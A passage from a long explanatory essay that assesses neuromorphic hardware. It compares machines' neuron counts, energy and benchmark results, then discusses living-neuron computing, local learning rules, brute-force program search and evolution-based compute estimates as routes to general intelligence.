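*Neuromorphic computing at scale* (Kudithipudi, Schuman and colleagues, 2025), a review in *Nature*, charts the field's growth by the number of neurons in each machine. The table's counts for TrueNorth and the two SpiNNaker machines come from that chart. Intel gave the figure for Hala Point when it announced the machine in 2024, and Zhejiang University did the same for Darwin Monkey in 2025.

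| Machine | Neurons | Power | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurogrid, Stanford | 1 million | A few watts | Research machine, first ran in 2009 |
| TrueNorth, IBM | 67 million in the largest system | 0.065 W per million-neuron chip | Discontinued |
| SpiNNaker, Manchester | 235 million | About 100,000 W | Has a successor, SpiNNaker 2 |
| SpiNNaker 2, Dresden | 5.2 billion | 0.72 W per chip | Running since 2025, chips on sale |
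| Hala Point, Intel | 1.15 billion | Up to 2,600 W | Research prototype at Sandia |
| Darwin Monkey, Zhejiang | Over 2 billion | About 2,000 W | Research machine |

The designs differ a lot. Neurogrid's neurons were analogue circuits, while SpiNNaker simulates its neurons in software on 1,036,800 simple ARM cores. Hala Point contains 1,152 of Intel's Loihi 2 chips, and Darwin Monkey contains 960 of Zhejiang's Darwin 3 chips. Darwin Monkey replaced a 2020 machine that had 120 million neurons.

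Neuron counts make the machines look closer to a brain than they are. Hala Point has 128 billion synapses, or about 110 per neuron, which is about 0.13% of a brain's 10^14 synapses in total. At full power it uses 2.3 microwatts per neuron, roughly 10,000 times as much as a brain, though Intel says it can run its neurons 20 times faster than a brain does.

Power use doesn't seem to have stopped anyone from building a much larger machine. A TrueNorth chip has 4,096 cores, so the network of 2.08 billion cores that IBM simulated on Sequoia would need about 508,000 chips. At 65 milliwatts each, they would use 33 kilowatts, a third of what SpiNNaker uses. IBM never built this machine, and Katti and colleagues report that TrueNorth has reached the end of its life. Kudithipudi and colleagues point out that the basic units of IBM's later NorthPole chip are not neurons.

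### Results by task

In 2021 Mike Davies and colleagues at Intel reviewed the results from the first Loihi chip in *Advancing Neuromorphic Computing with Loihi*. Feedforward networks, in which signals pass through the layers in one direction only, gained little or nothing from running on the chip. Networks that used feedback, precise spike times and sparse activity cut the energy and delay of some computations by factors of ten to a thousand or more.

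One of the best results came from using the Loihi chip to rebuild a signal from as few stored patterns as possible, a problem that suits it very well. Each neuron stands for a pattern, and the neurons inhibit each other until only a few useful ones stay active. Engineers judged the result by multiplying the energy used by the time taken, and Loihi's total was more than a thousand times lower than a conventional solver's. For example, a chip that used 30 times less energy and finished 35 times sooner would achieve a reduction of that size.

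In 2019, Peter Blouw and colleagues compared how much energy different chips used to recognise a spoken keyword. Loihi used about 0.27 millijoules per recording, compared with 1.5 for a low-power conventional chip and about 30 for a GPU, with nearly the same accuracy. The GPU was still faster than Loihi, even though it processed one recording at a time, which wastes most of its capacity.

Loihi has also flown a small drone. Federico Paredes-Vallés and colleagues reported in 2024 that a network on the chip turned camera signals into steering commands 200 times a second. Running the network added only 7 to 12 milliwatts to the idle hardware's 0.94 watts. The team had trained the network's vision part on recorded data and evolved its control part in a simulator, so the network did not learn to fly on the chip.

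Katti and colleagues say that most neuromorphic processors still run networks trained on conventional hardware. They consider low-power sensing and robotics the most promising uses, and doubt that data centres will soon install racks of neuromorphic chips beside their GPUs. The neuromorphic engineer Giacomo Indiveri gives Physics World similar examples, such as a wristband that detects medical problems without a phone connection. In the same article, the AI researcher Yann LeCun says, "I am interested, but I am sceptical", because he thinks steady progress in ordinary digital chips may be more promising.

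According to published specifications, Loihi 2 can perform about 15 trillion operations per joule, compared with 5.65 trillion for an H100. By Olin-Ammentorp's estimate, the brain performs between 3.5 and 35 trillion synaptic operations per joule, so by these figures Loihi 2 is already as efficient as a brain. Matching the peak speed of one H100 would take 117 Loihi 2 chips. They would use about 264 watts instead of 700, but need more than four times the silicon area.

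### Language models on neuromorphic chips

In 2023 Khaleelulla Khan Nazeer and colleagues put a language model on a SpiNNaker 2 chip and described it as the first on any neuromorphic device. The model matched the quality of LSTMs, a type of network that transformers had largely replaced several years earlier. The chip also used much less energy than conventional hardware when handling one request at a time.

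*Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2* describes a language model with 370 million weights, redesigned to replace most multiplications with additions. In preliminary results, the model running on Loihi 2 produced text up to three times as fast as transformers running on a small GPU for devices such as robots, and used half the energy. A test on a GPU showed that rounding the weights to suit Loihi 2 did not reduce accuracy.

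These are useful savings, but the model is tiny by current standards. According to Katti and colleagues, GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, has more than a trillion weights, about 2,700 times as many. The comparison was also with a small GPU serving one user, which can't gain efficiency by batching requests. Zhejiang University says Darwin Monkey has run a DeepSeek model on reasoning and mathematics problems, but its announcement gave no scores to compare with a GPU's.

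A port like this tests the chip's efficiency, not its intelligence, because the model learned on conventional hardware.

### A direct contest

The cortical microcircuit, a small cortex model that became a standard test for neuromorphic hardware, allows a fairer comparison. *Sub-realtime simulation of a neuronal network of natural density* (2021) explains that the model has a realistic number of synapses per neuron, while larger networks are less densely connected and therefore easier to simulate relative to their size.

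*Constructive community race* (Senk, Kurth and colleagues, 2025) collects results from many machines that simulate the same network, which has on the order of 100,000 neurons and a billion synapses. In ten seconds of simulated activity, the neurons fire about 2.47 million times, causing about 9.6 billion synaptic events. A result counts only if its firing rates and other statistics match reference data. The paper then compares the machines' energy per synaptic event, preferably measured at the power socket, and their slowdown factor, which is below 1 when a simulation runs faster than a real brain.

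| Year | Hardware | Slowdown factor | Microjoules per synaptic event | Chip generation (nanometres) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | SpiNNaker, 6 boards | 20 | 4.4 | 130 |
| 2018 | Ordinary processors, 12 nodes | 2.5 | 9.9 | 22 |
| 2018 | One Nvidia V100 GPU | 1.8 | 0.47 | 12 |
| 2019 | SpiNNaker, 12 boards | 1 | 0.60 | 130 |
| 2022 | Ordinary processors, 2 nodes | 0.53 | 0.48 | 7 |
| 2022 | IBM cluster, 345 FPGA nodes | 0.25 | 0.28 | 28 |
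| 2023 | One Nvidia RTX 4090 GPU | 0.27 | 0.074 | 5 |
| 2023 | neuroAIx, 35 FPGAs | 0.05 | 0.048 | 28 |

SpiNNaker's first result was disappointing. Its designers had planned for steps of a millisecond, but this model needs steps of a tenth of a millisecond to be accurate. *Real-Time Cortical Simulation on Neuromorphic Hardware* (2019) notes that SpiNNaker's energy use was also far higher than earlier estimates of 0.02 and 0.11 microjoules per event. The Manchester team then reorganised the software and doubled the number of boards, which made the simulation 20 times faster on the same type of chip and showed that poor software had been limiting the hardware's performance.

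In 2019, SpiNNaker became the first machine to run the network in real time, but GPUs and ordinary processors overtook it within three years. By 2023, a single gaming GPU ran the network nearly four times faster than SpiNNaker's 576 chips and used an eighth of the energy.

The comparison puts SpiNNaker at a disadvantage because its chips belong to a much older generation. Halving the size of a chip's features fits about four times as many transistors on it. Senk and colleagues project that if speed grew in proportion to the number of transistors, SpiNNaker's design, built on modern chips, would beat every recent GPU and ordinary processor. They expect its actual successor, SpiNNaker 2, to be about ten times as energy-efficient, which would bring it to 0.06 microjoules, only slightly better than the 2023 graphics card.

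The fastest digital machine, neuroAIx, ran 20 times faster than real time. It used reconfigurable FPGA chips with a communication system designed for spikes. Special-purpose design therefore helps a lot, even on chips not made to resemble neurons.

BrainScaleS, an analogue machine in which each neuron has its own circuit, was faster still. It ran the network 10,000 times faster than real time and used no more than 0.012 microjoules per synaptic event. But one wafer has only 43 million synapses, so the team had to shrink the model, and Senk and colleagues left the result out of their main comparison. Even 0.012 microjoules is at least 15,000 times the 19 to 760 femtojoules they give for a biological synaptic event (a femtojoule is a billionth of a microjoule).

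In these results, the RTX 4090 used about 400,000 times as much energy per synaptic event as the H100's published specification implies per operation. Some of that energy went to updating neurons and running the rest of the computer, but the specification also assumes an orderly stream of data, which spikes don't provide. Loihi 2 may also fall short of its published figure on a network like this one.

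The contest also leaves out learning. The statistical checks give the same results if every synapse in a group has the group's average strength, so they don't show whether a machine stored the individual strengths correctly. IBM's cluster regenerated its synapses as needed instead of storing them. Senk and colleagues say their measures don't cover how well a system solves a task, so a machine can win the contest without being able to perform any task.

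### What the field says it lacks

Kudithipudi and her 22 co-authors, who include designers of Loihi and SpiNNaker, are optimistic about neuromorphic computing, but they say its features "do not offer a magical solution". They ask when the field will have its AlexNet moment, referring to the image-recognition network that persuaded many researchers in 2012 to take deep learning seriously.

Much of what the review finds missing is software. A programmer who uses GPUs can describe a network in a few lines, and standard tools will optimise it and run it on many kinds of chip. Neuromorphic programmers often have to work with the details of one chip, and their programs don't transfer easily to another. The review also calls for agreed benchmarks and hardware that outsiders can try.

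Two of the other gaps are more fundamental. The field has no strong theory of how to build computations from neurons, and the review questions whether neurons and synapses are the right level of detail to copy. The field also has no mathematical proof that neuromorphic machines have an advantage on any important problem. Quantum computing has such a result for factoring large numbers, and according to the review, this has attracted more investment than neuromorphic computing's "existence proof", the human brain.

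Researchers who spoke about the field in 2026 were similarly careful. Oliver Rhodes of the University of Manchester told Scallan, in *Rebuilding the brain with neuromorphic computing* (2026), that the brain is hard to use as a blueprint because so much about it remains unknown. He added that keeping memory close to the processors saves energy but restricts the algorithms they can run, so his group has to design algorithms to fit. Paul Detterer of imec, a Belgian research centre, told IO+, in *The future of computing will not be solved by a faster chip* (2026), that his team's first spiking chips were very efficient but had few uses. The team now combines spiking circuits with more general ones.

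Mihai Petrovici of the University of Bern argues that neuromorphic hardware can be faster and use less energy, according to The Transmitter's *How neuromorphic computing could improve AI* (2026). The same interview appears as Theoretical Neuroscience Podcast's *On neuromorphic computing*, and the papers listed there include his group's work on how neurons could learn by something like backpropagation, the standard method for training artificial networks. That research would be unnecessary if the hardware supplied its own way of learning.

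### Living neurons

Cultured neurons are a limiting case because living tissue is naturally parallel, has memory and works without a clock. They also have real synapses that change with use, so the objection that the hardware imitates the brain too crudely does not apply to them.

In 2022 Brett Kagan and colleagues at the Australian company Cortical Labs described cultures of roughly 800,000 human or mouse neurons that played a version of the video game Pong. Electrodes signalled the position of the ball, and the activity of certain groups of neurons moved the paddle. The cultures received a short, regular signal after a hit and four seconds of random stimulation after a miss. Within five minutes they were keeping the ball in play for longer, though the rallies were still short. Cultures without this feedback did not improve.

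This is good evidence that neurons in a dish can adapt. The experimenters did not program a learning rule, but they chose which neurons controlled the paddle and what feedback to give. In 2019, Timo Wunderlich and colleagues showed that a much smaller electronic network, with 32 silicon neurons on a BrainScaleS chip, could learn to follow the ball in a similar game, though the researchers had to supply the learning rule. The chip used about a thousand times less energy than a software simulation of the same network.

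Another group, led by Feng Guo, used a brain organoid (a small ball of brain tissue grown from stem cells) to identify which of eight people was speaking. Accuracy rose from about 51% to 78% with training, but an ordinary computer had to interpret the tissue's activity. When the researchers blocked changes in the synapses with a drug, the improvement disappeared, so the tissue had done some of the learning.

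In August 2026 the National University of Singapore, Cortical Labs and a data-centre company unveiled a rack of 20 units with about 800,000 human neurons each, or 16 million in total. IO+'s *World's first data center rack with living neurons unveiled* (2026) says a frog has about as many. The neurons live for about six months and then need replacing. Nobody has published benchmarks for the rack, so it is unclear how much computing it can do.

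The rack isn't really comparable to a frog's brain, because each of its 20 cultures grows on a separate chip and any signals between them have to pass through electronics. The rack also uses 800 to 1,000 watts, mostly for equipment other than the neurons. That is more than 200,000 times as much power per neuron as a human brain uses.

A single unit has nearly as many neurons as a honeybee, which has about a million. A bee can navigate, recognise patterns and learn which flowers are worth visiting. The published cultures do nothing comparable, although their neurons are at least as complex as a bee's. Supporters can fairly reply that cultured neurons are immature, grow in a thin layer and receive very little information, but this means that the three properties are not enough without the right anatomy and development.

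### Too small, or short of software?

Lack of size can't explain why nobody has reported anything like a bee's range of abilities on Hala Point, which has about a thousand times as many neurons as a bee. Defenders of neuromorphic hardware often say that the machines are still too small to show what they can do, and nobody can rule out that a larger one would behave differently. No machine in the table has more than about a sixteenth of a human brain's neurons, and none has reached the 10 billion that Kudithipudi and colleagues expected a system to have by 2026. But they don't treat size as decisive either, since AlexNet ran on only two GPUs and they think a neuromorphic breakthrough might also come from a small system.

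The complaint about software is better supported, including by SpiNNaker's 20-fold improvement in a year. Better tools would probably make the chips useful for many more tasks. But a defender who asks for a designed learning method has moved from the strong reading to the learning or enabling reading.

One argument for the enabling reading is the hardware lottery, the tendency of ideas to succeed because they suit the available machines, as transformers suited GPUs. People may have missed a better learning rule for spiking networks because they had nothing fast enough to test it on. Shankar, Pan and colleagues (2025), who hope that neuromorphic hardware will contribute to general intelligence, list learning throughout life without forgetting earlier skills among the main unsolved problems.

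The microcircuit results weaken this excuse for small networks. Since about 2021, anyone with a good graphics card could run a network of 100,000 spiking neurons in roughly real time. A network of that size could in principle do a great deal, since a fruit fly's brain has only slightly more neurons. The excuse is still reasonable for larger networks. Senk and colleagues say that researchers can't yet use even the best simulators to study slow learning in models much bigger than the microcircuit, so machines such as SpiNNaker 2 could give them their first real chance to do so.

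## Could a large enough machine organise itself, or find the design by search?

Neuromorphic engineers still have to supply their machines with a learning method. Someone who thinks hardware is enough might hope that a very large network would organise itself without one, or that a very fast machine could find one by trying possibilities. In 1988 Hillis found the idea of a self-organising network seductive but impractical, though engineers have since used a modest version of it.

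### Random networks with a trained readout

Reservoir computing uses a network whose connections are random and never change. Herbert Jaeger proposed one form of it in 2001, and Wolfgang Maass, Thomas Natschläger and Henry Markram proposed another, with spiking neurons, in 2002. At each step, every unit mixes the new input with the previous activity of the other units. If **x** is the list of activities, **u** the input, and **W** and **V** grids of random weights, then

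**x**(t + 1) = f(**Wx**(t) + **Vu**(t)),

where f is a function that stops large values from growing without limit. A separate part, the readout, adds up the activities with adjustable weights to produce the output. Training changes only those weights, so it is quick and needs no more than the standard method for fitting a line to data.

The random network helps because it produces many combinations of recent inputs. Suppose the task is to output 1 if the last two input bits, a and b, differ, and 0 if they match. No weighted sum of a and b gives this output. But the output equals a + b − 2ab, so the readout can produce it if some weighted sum of the network's signals gives the product ab. In a large random network, such a sum very probably exists.

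In 2004, Jaeger and Harald Haas reported in *Science* that the method predicted a standard chaotic signal 2,400 times more accurately than earlier techniques. The nanowire networks that Rager and Webster describe use the same method, as does Oliveira Gomes and Rontani's clockless chip for recognising spoken digits.

But the reservoir hardly has to resemble a brain. In 2003 Chrisantha Fernando and Sampsa Sojakka used a bucket of water as one. Motors turned the inputs into ripples, a camera filmed the surface, and a simple trained readout used the pictures to solve the two-bit problem and to tell a spoken "zero" from a spoken "one". Water is parallel, holds ripples briefly and has no clock. The system could distinguish the two words only because the experimenters had chosen them, labelled the examples and trained the readout.

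A larger reservoir gives the readout more signals to combine, but this is an inefficient way to gain ability. An image with n black-and-white pixels has 2^n possible versions. To give any desired answer to each of them, the readout needs 2^n independent signals. For a 6-by-6 image that is about 69 billion, and a reservoir with as many units as the brain has neurons could just supply them. A 7-by-7 image would need a reservoir about 6,500 times the size of that one. Real tasks are far more regular and need far fewer signals, but the signals have to suit the task. Designers usually get such signals by training the connections inside the network too.

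### What local learning rules find

A network can also change its own connections as it runs. In spike-timing-dependent plasticity (STDP), a synapse grows stronger if the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one, and weaker if it fires just after. If the receiving neuron fires Δt milliseconds after the sender, a common version of the rule is

Δw = A × e^(−Δt/20) when Δt is positive,

Δw = −B × e^(Δt/20) when Δt is negative,

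where A and B set the size of the largest changes. A gap of 5 milliseconds gives 78% of the largest increase, and a gap of 40 gives 14%. The rule is local, because a synapse needs to register only the spikes on either side of it. That suits hardware with memory beside its processors, and *A Computational Perspective on NeuroAI and Synthetic Biological Intelligence* notes that Intel's Loihi has circuits for updating its synapses on the chip.

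STDP can find patterns in unlabelled input. In 2008 Timothée Masquelier and colleagues simulated a neuron that received spikes from 2,000 others. A 50-millisecond pattern recurred at irregular intervals among random activity, and nothing in the input marked where it began. The neuron usually learned to fire near the start of the pattern whenever it appeared.

Peter Diehl and Matthew Cook tried STDP on handwritten digits in 2015. The neurons in their network inhibited each other, so different neurons came to respond to different shapes. A neuron that fired too often became harder to excite. Diehl and Cook used the correct labels only after training, to record which digit each neuron responded to most. With 100 neurons the network identified 83% of new digits, and with 6,400 it identified 95%.

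This result supports the idea that hardware helps, since the larger network used the same rule and made 70% fewer errors. But it had 64 times as many neurons, and simple networks trained with labels from the start exceed 98% accuracy. The result also depended on design, since Diehl and Cook chose the competition between neurons and the limit on overactive ones, and presented the digits one at a time, already centred.

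A deeper limitation is that plain STDP records which events go together, whether or not they are useful. A network that watched chess games might learn which positions are common, but it would not favour the winning ones without some signal of success. The neurotransmitter dopamine may provide such a signal in the brain, according to *The brain as a blueprint*, but a single signal sent to the whole brain probably can't identify which synapses contributed to the success.

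The same survey describes Burstprop, which uses bursts of spikes to signal to each neuron how its activity contributed to an error. On handwritten digits, it did about as well as the standard training method on networks of the same design. But it approximates that method, and somebody still has to provide the right answers.

STDP may not be the brain's main learning rule. Biologists have studied it largely in slices of tissue, where it takes many repetitions and depends on gaps of milliseconds between spikes. A rat can learn a place in one visit, apparently through a different process that links events several seconds apart. Engineers who want to copy the brain's learning rule therefore don't yet know which rule to use.

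### Elephants and genomes

Brains seem to need more than a large number of neurons. In 2014 Suzana Herculano-Houzel and colleagues counted about 257 billion neurons in an African elephant's brain, three times as many as in a human brain. About 251 billion of them are in the cerebellum, which helps control movement. The elephant's cortex has only 5.6 billion, compared with about 16 billion in a human's.

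Elephants are clever, but they don't have three times our general intelligence. The cerebellum is parallel, has memory and works without a clock, so this is fairly strong evidence against counting neurons without regard to their arrangement. A rare medical condition provides further evidence. The human cerebellum normally holds about four fifths of the brain's neurons, yet in 2014 doctors in China described a 24-year-old woman who was born without one and had mild to moderate difficulties.

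A defender can reply that only cortical neurons matter, but this adds a condition about structure and still may not be enough. A 2014 study of long-finned pilot whales estimated that they have 37 billion cortical neurons, compared with about 20 billion in humans by a similar method. Whales are hard to test and have no hands, so people may underestimate them, but nobody has shown that they have anything like a human's range of abilities.

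Comparisons among primates give more support to the view that hardware matters. The human brain has roughly as many neurons as one would expect in a primate brain of its size. Human and chimpanzee genomes also differ in only about 1% of the single letters that can be directly matched between them, and many of those differences probably have nothing to do with the brain. So once the primate brain plan had evolved, enlarging it may have accounted for much of the difference in intelligence between chimpanzees and humans.

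The genome also limits how much of the plan can be innate. The human genome has about 3 billion letters of 2 bits each, for a total of 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. With 37 bits to name each target neuron, a list of 10^14 synapses would take 3.7 × 10^15 bits, about 600,000 times what the genome can hold. By contrast, a list of a roundworm's several thousand synapses would take up less than a thousandth of its genome. The human genome must therefore contain compact rules for wiring, and experience must determine much of the rest.

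In 2019 the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in *Nature Communications* that these rules account for most of what animals can do. Spiders hunt as soon as they hatch and colts walk within hours of birth, before they could have learned much. He called the genome's small size a "genomic bottleneck" and thought it might be an advantage, because it limits evolution to wiring rules that work in many situations. Zador and his colleagues later compressed the weights of trained artificial networks by factors of a hundred or more and found that networks rebuilt from the compressed weights could still perform well before any further training.

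Other researchers think that human intelligence comes mostly from learning. Byrnes argues that the cortex, the cerebellum and some related structures, about 96% of the brain's volume, start out with no useful content and learn it during life. This view fits a 2000 report by Mriganka Sur and colleagues on ferrets in which surgeons had redirected signals from the eye to the hearing part of the brain soon after birth. That tissue came to respond to visual patterns, and the ferrets used it to see, though less sharply than normal. A general learning method in the cortex would explain this better than detailed innate wiring for hearing.

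Byrnes still thinks a blank cortex would not be enough, because the learning parts of the brain need innate drives to determine what is worth pursuing, and the rest of the brain, including the hypothalamus and brainstem, supplies them. On both views, the rules came from natural selection, whether they were mostly for wiring or mostly for learning, and a machine's builder has to get them from somewhere too.

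### Trying every program

The best argument that hardware alone could yield general intelligence is that, with enough of it, crude search would work. If some program is generally intelligent, a machine that tries every program will eventually run it, without anyone having to understand intelligence first.

Leonid Levin worked out an efficient way to do this in 1973. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, explains that Levin search runs all programs side by side and gives a program of l bits a share of 2^(−l) of the total time. Each extra bit halves the share, which keeps the shares from adding up to more than the whole. Whenever a program produces an answer, the search checks it and stops if it is right. If a program of l bits would solve the problem in time T, including the check, the search takes at most

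2^l × T.

For example, a machine searching for the factors of a large number can check an answer by multiplying. If a 20-bit program could find the factors in a second, Levin search would find them within 2^20 seconds, or about 12 days, even if nobody knew the program existed.

The search needs a quick way to recognise the right answer. Factors can be checked by multiplying them, but no similar test exists for general intelligence. A candidate might need years of experience before it did anything interesting, and even then the search would need some way to judge it. Hutter proposed another algorithm that replaces the factor of 2^l with a factor of 5, but it first has to search through mathematical proofs. If the shortest proof it needs is 1,000 bits long, his formula allows for more than 10^300 steps before the factor of 5 matters. The algorithm also requires an exact specification of the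 problem, and he says that for poorly specified problems it "does not help at all".

A different design, Hutter's AIXI, uses rewards in place of a specification. *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2000) describes an agent that repeatedly takes an action and receives an observation and a reward. The agent considers every computable environment that fits its experience so far, gives more weight to those with shorter programs, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward. No computer can do this exactly, so Hutter also defined a limited version, AIXItl. His longer account, *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, gives its steps.

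1. Before it starts, the machine generates every possible proof of a certain length. It keeps the programs that it can prove will never overstate the reward they expect.
2. It discards any program longer than l bits.
3. In each cycle, it runs all the remaining programs for up to t steps. Each one proposes an action and says how much reward it expects.
4. The machine takes the action with the highest promised reward, receives the next observation and reward, and goes back to step 3.

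Hutter proved that AIXItl does at least as well, on a measure based on these promises, as any program within the limits that has a short enough proof. The code for AIXItl is very short, so if a human-level program with a suitable proof exists, a small amount of code and a big enough computer would match it, at least on that measure. In principle, then, hardware can replace almost all of the design work.

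In practice it can't, because each cycle takes on the order of 2^l × t steps. Suppose every program needs a billion steps to choose an action, and the computer performs 10^18 steps a second, about as many as a leading supercomputer.

| Longest program | Equivalent text | Programs to run | Time for one action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 bits | 6 characters | 10^15 | 13 days |
| 100 bits | 12 characters | 10^30 | 40 trillion years |
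| 1,000 bits | 125 characters | 10^301 | 3 × 10^284 years |

At 100 bits, one action already takes about 3,000 times the age of the universe. The physicist Seth Lloyd estimated in 2002 that the observable universe could have performed at most about 10^120 operations since the big bang, which is too few to run every 400-bit (50-character) program for a single step. The table also leaves out the search for proofs, which Hutter says typically takes much longer than the cycles. He concludes that a direct implementation is possible only in toy environments, if at all.

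Parallel hardware is well suited to this search, but doubling the number of processors lets the machine try programs only one bit longer, an obstacle to brute force that Moravec described.

AIXItl also needs a source of rewards, and a poor one would hold it back however fast the computer was. Like Turing, Hutter thinks an agent learns slowly from rewards alone. An agent rewarded only for winning at chess would probably take too long to learn, and examples of good games would help it more. He also points out that a robot whose battery runs flat gets no second chance to learn about charging, so it needs some built-in abilities to survive.

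### Rerunning evolution

A more informative test of success can greatly reduce the computing a search needs. Suppose a search has to find a particular string of 100 bits. If the test returns only "right" or "wrong", the search may need about 10^30 tries. If the test also gives the number of correct bits, the search can flip one bit at a time, keep each flip that helps, and finish in about a hundred tries.

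Evolution works more like the second search, which makes it a more promising model. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computing all the nervous systems in our evolutionary past had done. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, quotes her calculation. Nervous systems appeared about 600 million years ago, or roughly 10^16 seconds. She took the typical ancestor to be something like a nematode, a tiny worm, performing 10^4 operations a second, with about 10^21 of them alive at any time. That gives

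10^16 × 10^21 × 10^4 = 10^41 operations.

A billion H100 GPUs, each performing about 10^15 operations a second, would take around three billion years to perform these 10^41 operations, longer than nervous systems have existed. Yet blind search would need far more. 10^41 is about 2^136, which is not enough operations to run every 140-bit program for even one step, and the human genome has 6 billion bits. Evolution must therefore have worked through small improvements, each of which already helped the animal that had it.

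Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, made a similar estimate from insects. They assumed about 10^25 neurons are alive at any time and estimated that simulating a billion years of them in one year would take 10^31 to 10^44 operations per second, depending mostly on how much detail each neuron needs. They thought engineers could do much better than nature, because much of natural selection goes into things like the contest between parasites and immune systems. But they couldn't say whether this would reduce the computation by a factor of 10^5 or 10^25, so the estimate can't settle whether the plan is feasible.

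These figures also cover only the animals' neurons. Sempere objects that a neuron's activity depends on what the animal senses, so the computer has to simulate a world as well. He suggests worlds ranging from the video game Minecraft, which he estimates needs about 5 × 10^11 operations a second, to a planet with a realistic atmosphere. One Minecraft world shared by all the animals would add almost nothing to the total. But if every nematode needed its own, the worlds would take 50 million times as much computation as the neurons, and the total would rise to about 5 × 10^48. Shulman and Bostrom expect a simple artificial world designed to reward reasoning to work better than a copy of nature, which seems likely, but somebody would have to design that world.

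An experiment with evolving computer programs shows how much a search can depend on rewards for intermediate steps. In *Nature* in 2003, Richard Lenski and colleagues described programs that copied themselves with random errors and received extra processor time for performing logical operations. When simpler operations also earned a reward, 23 of 50 populations evolved the most complex one, which compares two numbers bit by bit. When only that operation earned a reward, none of the 50 populations evolved it, although the computing was much the same.

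Natural selection had no designer to set its rewards, so a machine might not need one either, but it would still need an environment that favours intelligence. In the early 1990s, the biologist Thomas Ray tested evolution without designed rewards in a system called Tierra. He wrote one self-copying program of 80 instructions and let its descendants compete for memory and processor time, with survival as the only criterion. Parasites soon evolved that used other programs' copying instructions, followed by programs that exploited the parasites. These results were impressive, but the programs didn't become steadily more capable, and many became simpler in an environment where the shortest programs copied themselves fastest.

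### Was evolution lucky?

Even a perfect rerun of evolution might not produce intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom point out that people can only find themselves on a planet where evolution did produce it, and this would be true whether that happens on nearly every planet with life or on only one in 10^1000. If the true figure were one in a million, a builder would have to simulate about a million Earths to expect one success, and Cotra's estimate would rise to 10^47.

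How much we can infer from our existence about the odds of intelligence evolving depends on an unsettled question in philosophy. The self-sampling assumption is that you should reason as if you were a random member of the group of all observers like you. All of them evolved successfully, so the fact that you did is no evidence either way. The self-indication assumption adds that your existence favours theories on which there are more observers like you. If intelligence evolves easily, there are many more such observers, so this assumption makes it almost certain that intelligence is not extremely hard to evolve. Shulman and Bostrom note that some people will object to drawing such a strong conclusion from so little evidence.

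On the self-sampling view, better evidence comes from animals that are not our ancestors, such as Moravec's octopuses, because our existence guarantees that intelligence evolved in our line but not in theirs. Our last common ancestor with octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago. Crows and elephants also became intelligent separately from us. These cases make it less likely that getting from a worm to a clever animal takes extraordinary luck, and to that extent they support Moravec's premise. They don't show how hard it was for the first nervous systems to evolve, since all these animals inherited them, or how hard it was to get from a crow's abilities to a person's.

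### The price of not knowing the rule

*Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* connects these estimates to the dispute over innate structure. Anyone who uses evolution as the measure assumes that most of the work went into finding the brain's starting structure and learning rule, while anyone who uses a single human life assumes that most of it happens when the brain applies that rule.

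Cotra estimates that a human brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, or 6 × 10^23 over a twenty-year upbringing. Rerunning evolution would take more than 10^17 times as many, not counting what it would take to simulate a world or supply a second planet. A builder who already knew a learning rule as good as the brain's could avoid almost all of that computation.

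## What has scaling clocked parallel hardware shown?

Nobody fully knows the brain's learning rule, but AI researchers have one that works well on computers, called gradient descent. Deep learning uses it to train neural networks with many layers, and researchers have tried this on an enormous scale. This is by far the largest test of the learning reading, the view that hardware, a simple general learning rule and plenty of experience would be enough for general intelligence. The machines used are massively parallel, but they run on clocks and keep most of their memory outside their processors.

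### Learning by small corrections

Gradient descent measures how wrong a network's answers are and changes each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Suppose a network has one weight, w, and multiplies its input by it. The input is 2, the right answer is 10 and w is 3, so the network outputs 6. If the error is the square of the difference, it is 16. The slope of the error, or how fast it changes as w changes, is 2 × 2 × (6 − 10) = −16, so the error falls as w rises. The rule is

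new w = old w − η × slope,

where η sets the size of the step. If η is 0.1, w becomes 4.6, the output becomes 9.2 and the error falls to 0.64.

A large language model has billions of weights, and its error is measured on its predictions of the next token. Backpropagation finds the slope of the error for every weight by working backwards through the layers. The program then adjusts all the weights and moves on to the next batch of text. Developers usually follow this with reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever led to successful answers.

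Most of this work is multiplying grids of numbers, and a GPU can calculate many entries of the result at the same time. Batching makes its separate memory much less of a handicap. The clock isn't much of a handicap either, because every multiplication takes about the same time, so few circuits have to wait for a slow one.

No single processor could train a leading AI model in a reasonable time. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) uses a figure of 1.3 × 10^22 operations for a leading 2023 training run. A processor doing a billion operations a second would need about 400,000 years to finish it.

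### Two lessons from the same history

In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Rich Sutton argued that seventy years of AI research show that general methods that can use growing computing power work better in the long run. Researchers repeatedly built their own understanding of chess, Go, speech and vision into their programs. This helped at first, but progress levelled off, and as computers became faster, these programs were overtaken by ones that relied on search and learning.

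Sara Hooker drew a different lesson in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020). She argued that ideas that succeed because they suit the available hardware need not be better than ideas that fail. One of her examples is deep learning, whose main methods did poorly for two decades until researchers began using GPUs, chips developed for video games. In 2012 a team at Google used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to train a network with a billion connections. A year later, Adam Coates and colleagues trained one of the same size on three machines with GPUs.

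The choice of hardware can also affect which ideas researchers try next. In an Effective Altruism Forum post written soon after GPT-4 came out, Brian explains that programmers write tuned code for popular GPU operations. A network that needs uncommon operations runs slowly until someone tunes code for those too, so researchers mostly experiment with what is already fast.

Sutton thinks the successful methods had to wait for enough computing power, which supports the view that hardware enables progress. But he doesn't suggest that hardware is enough on its own, because people still had to supply the search and learning methods. Hooker's account is a reason not to conclude too much from the success of GPUs, since researchers with fast clockless machines might have found different methods that suited them.

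### What the systems can do

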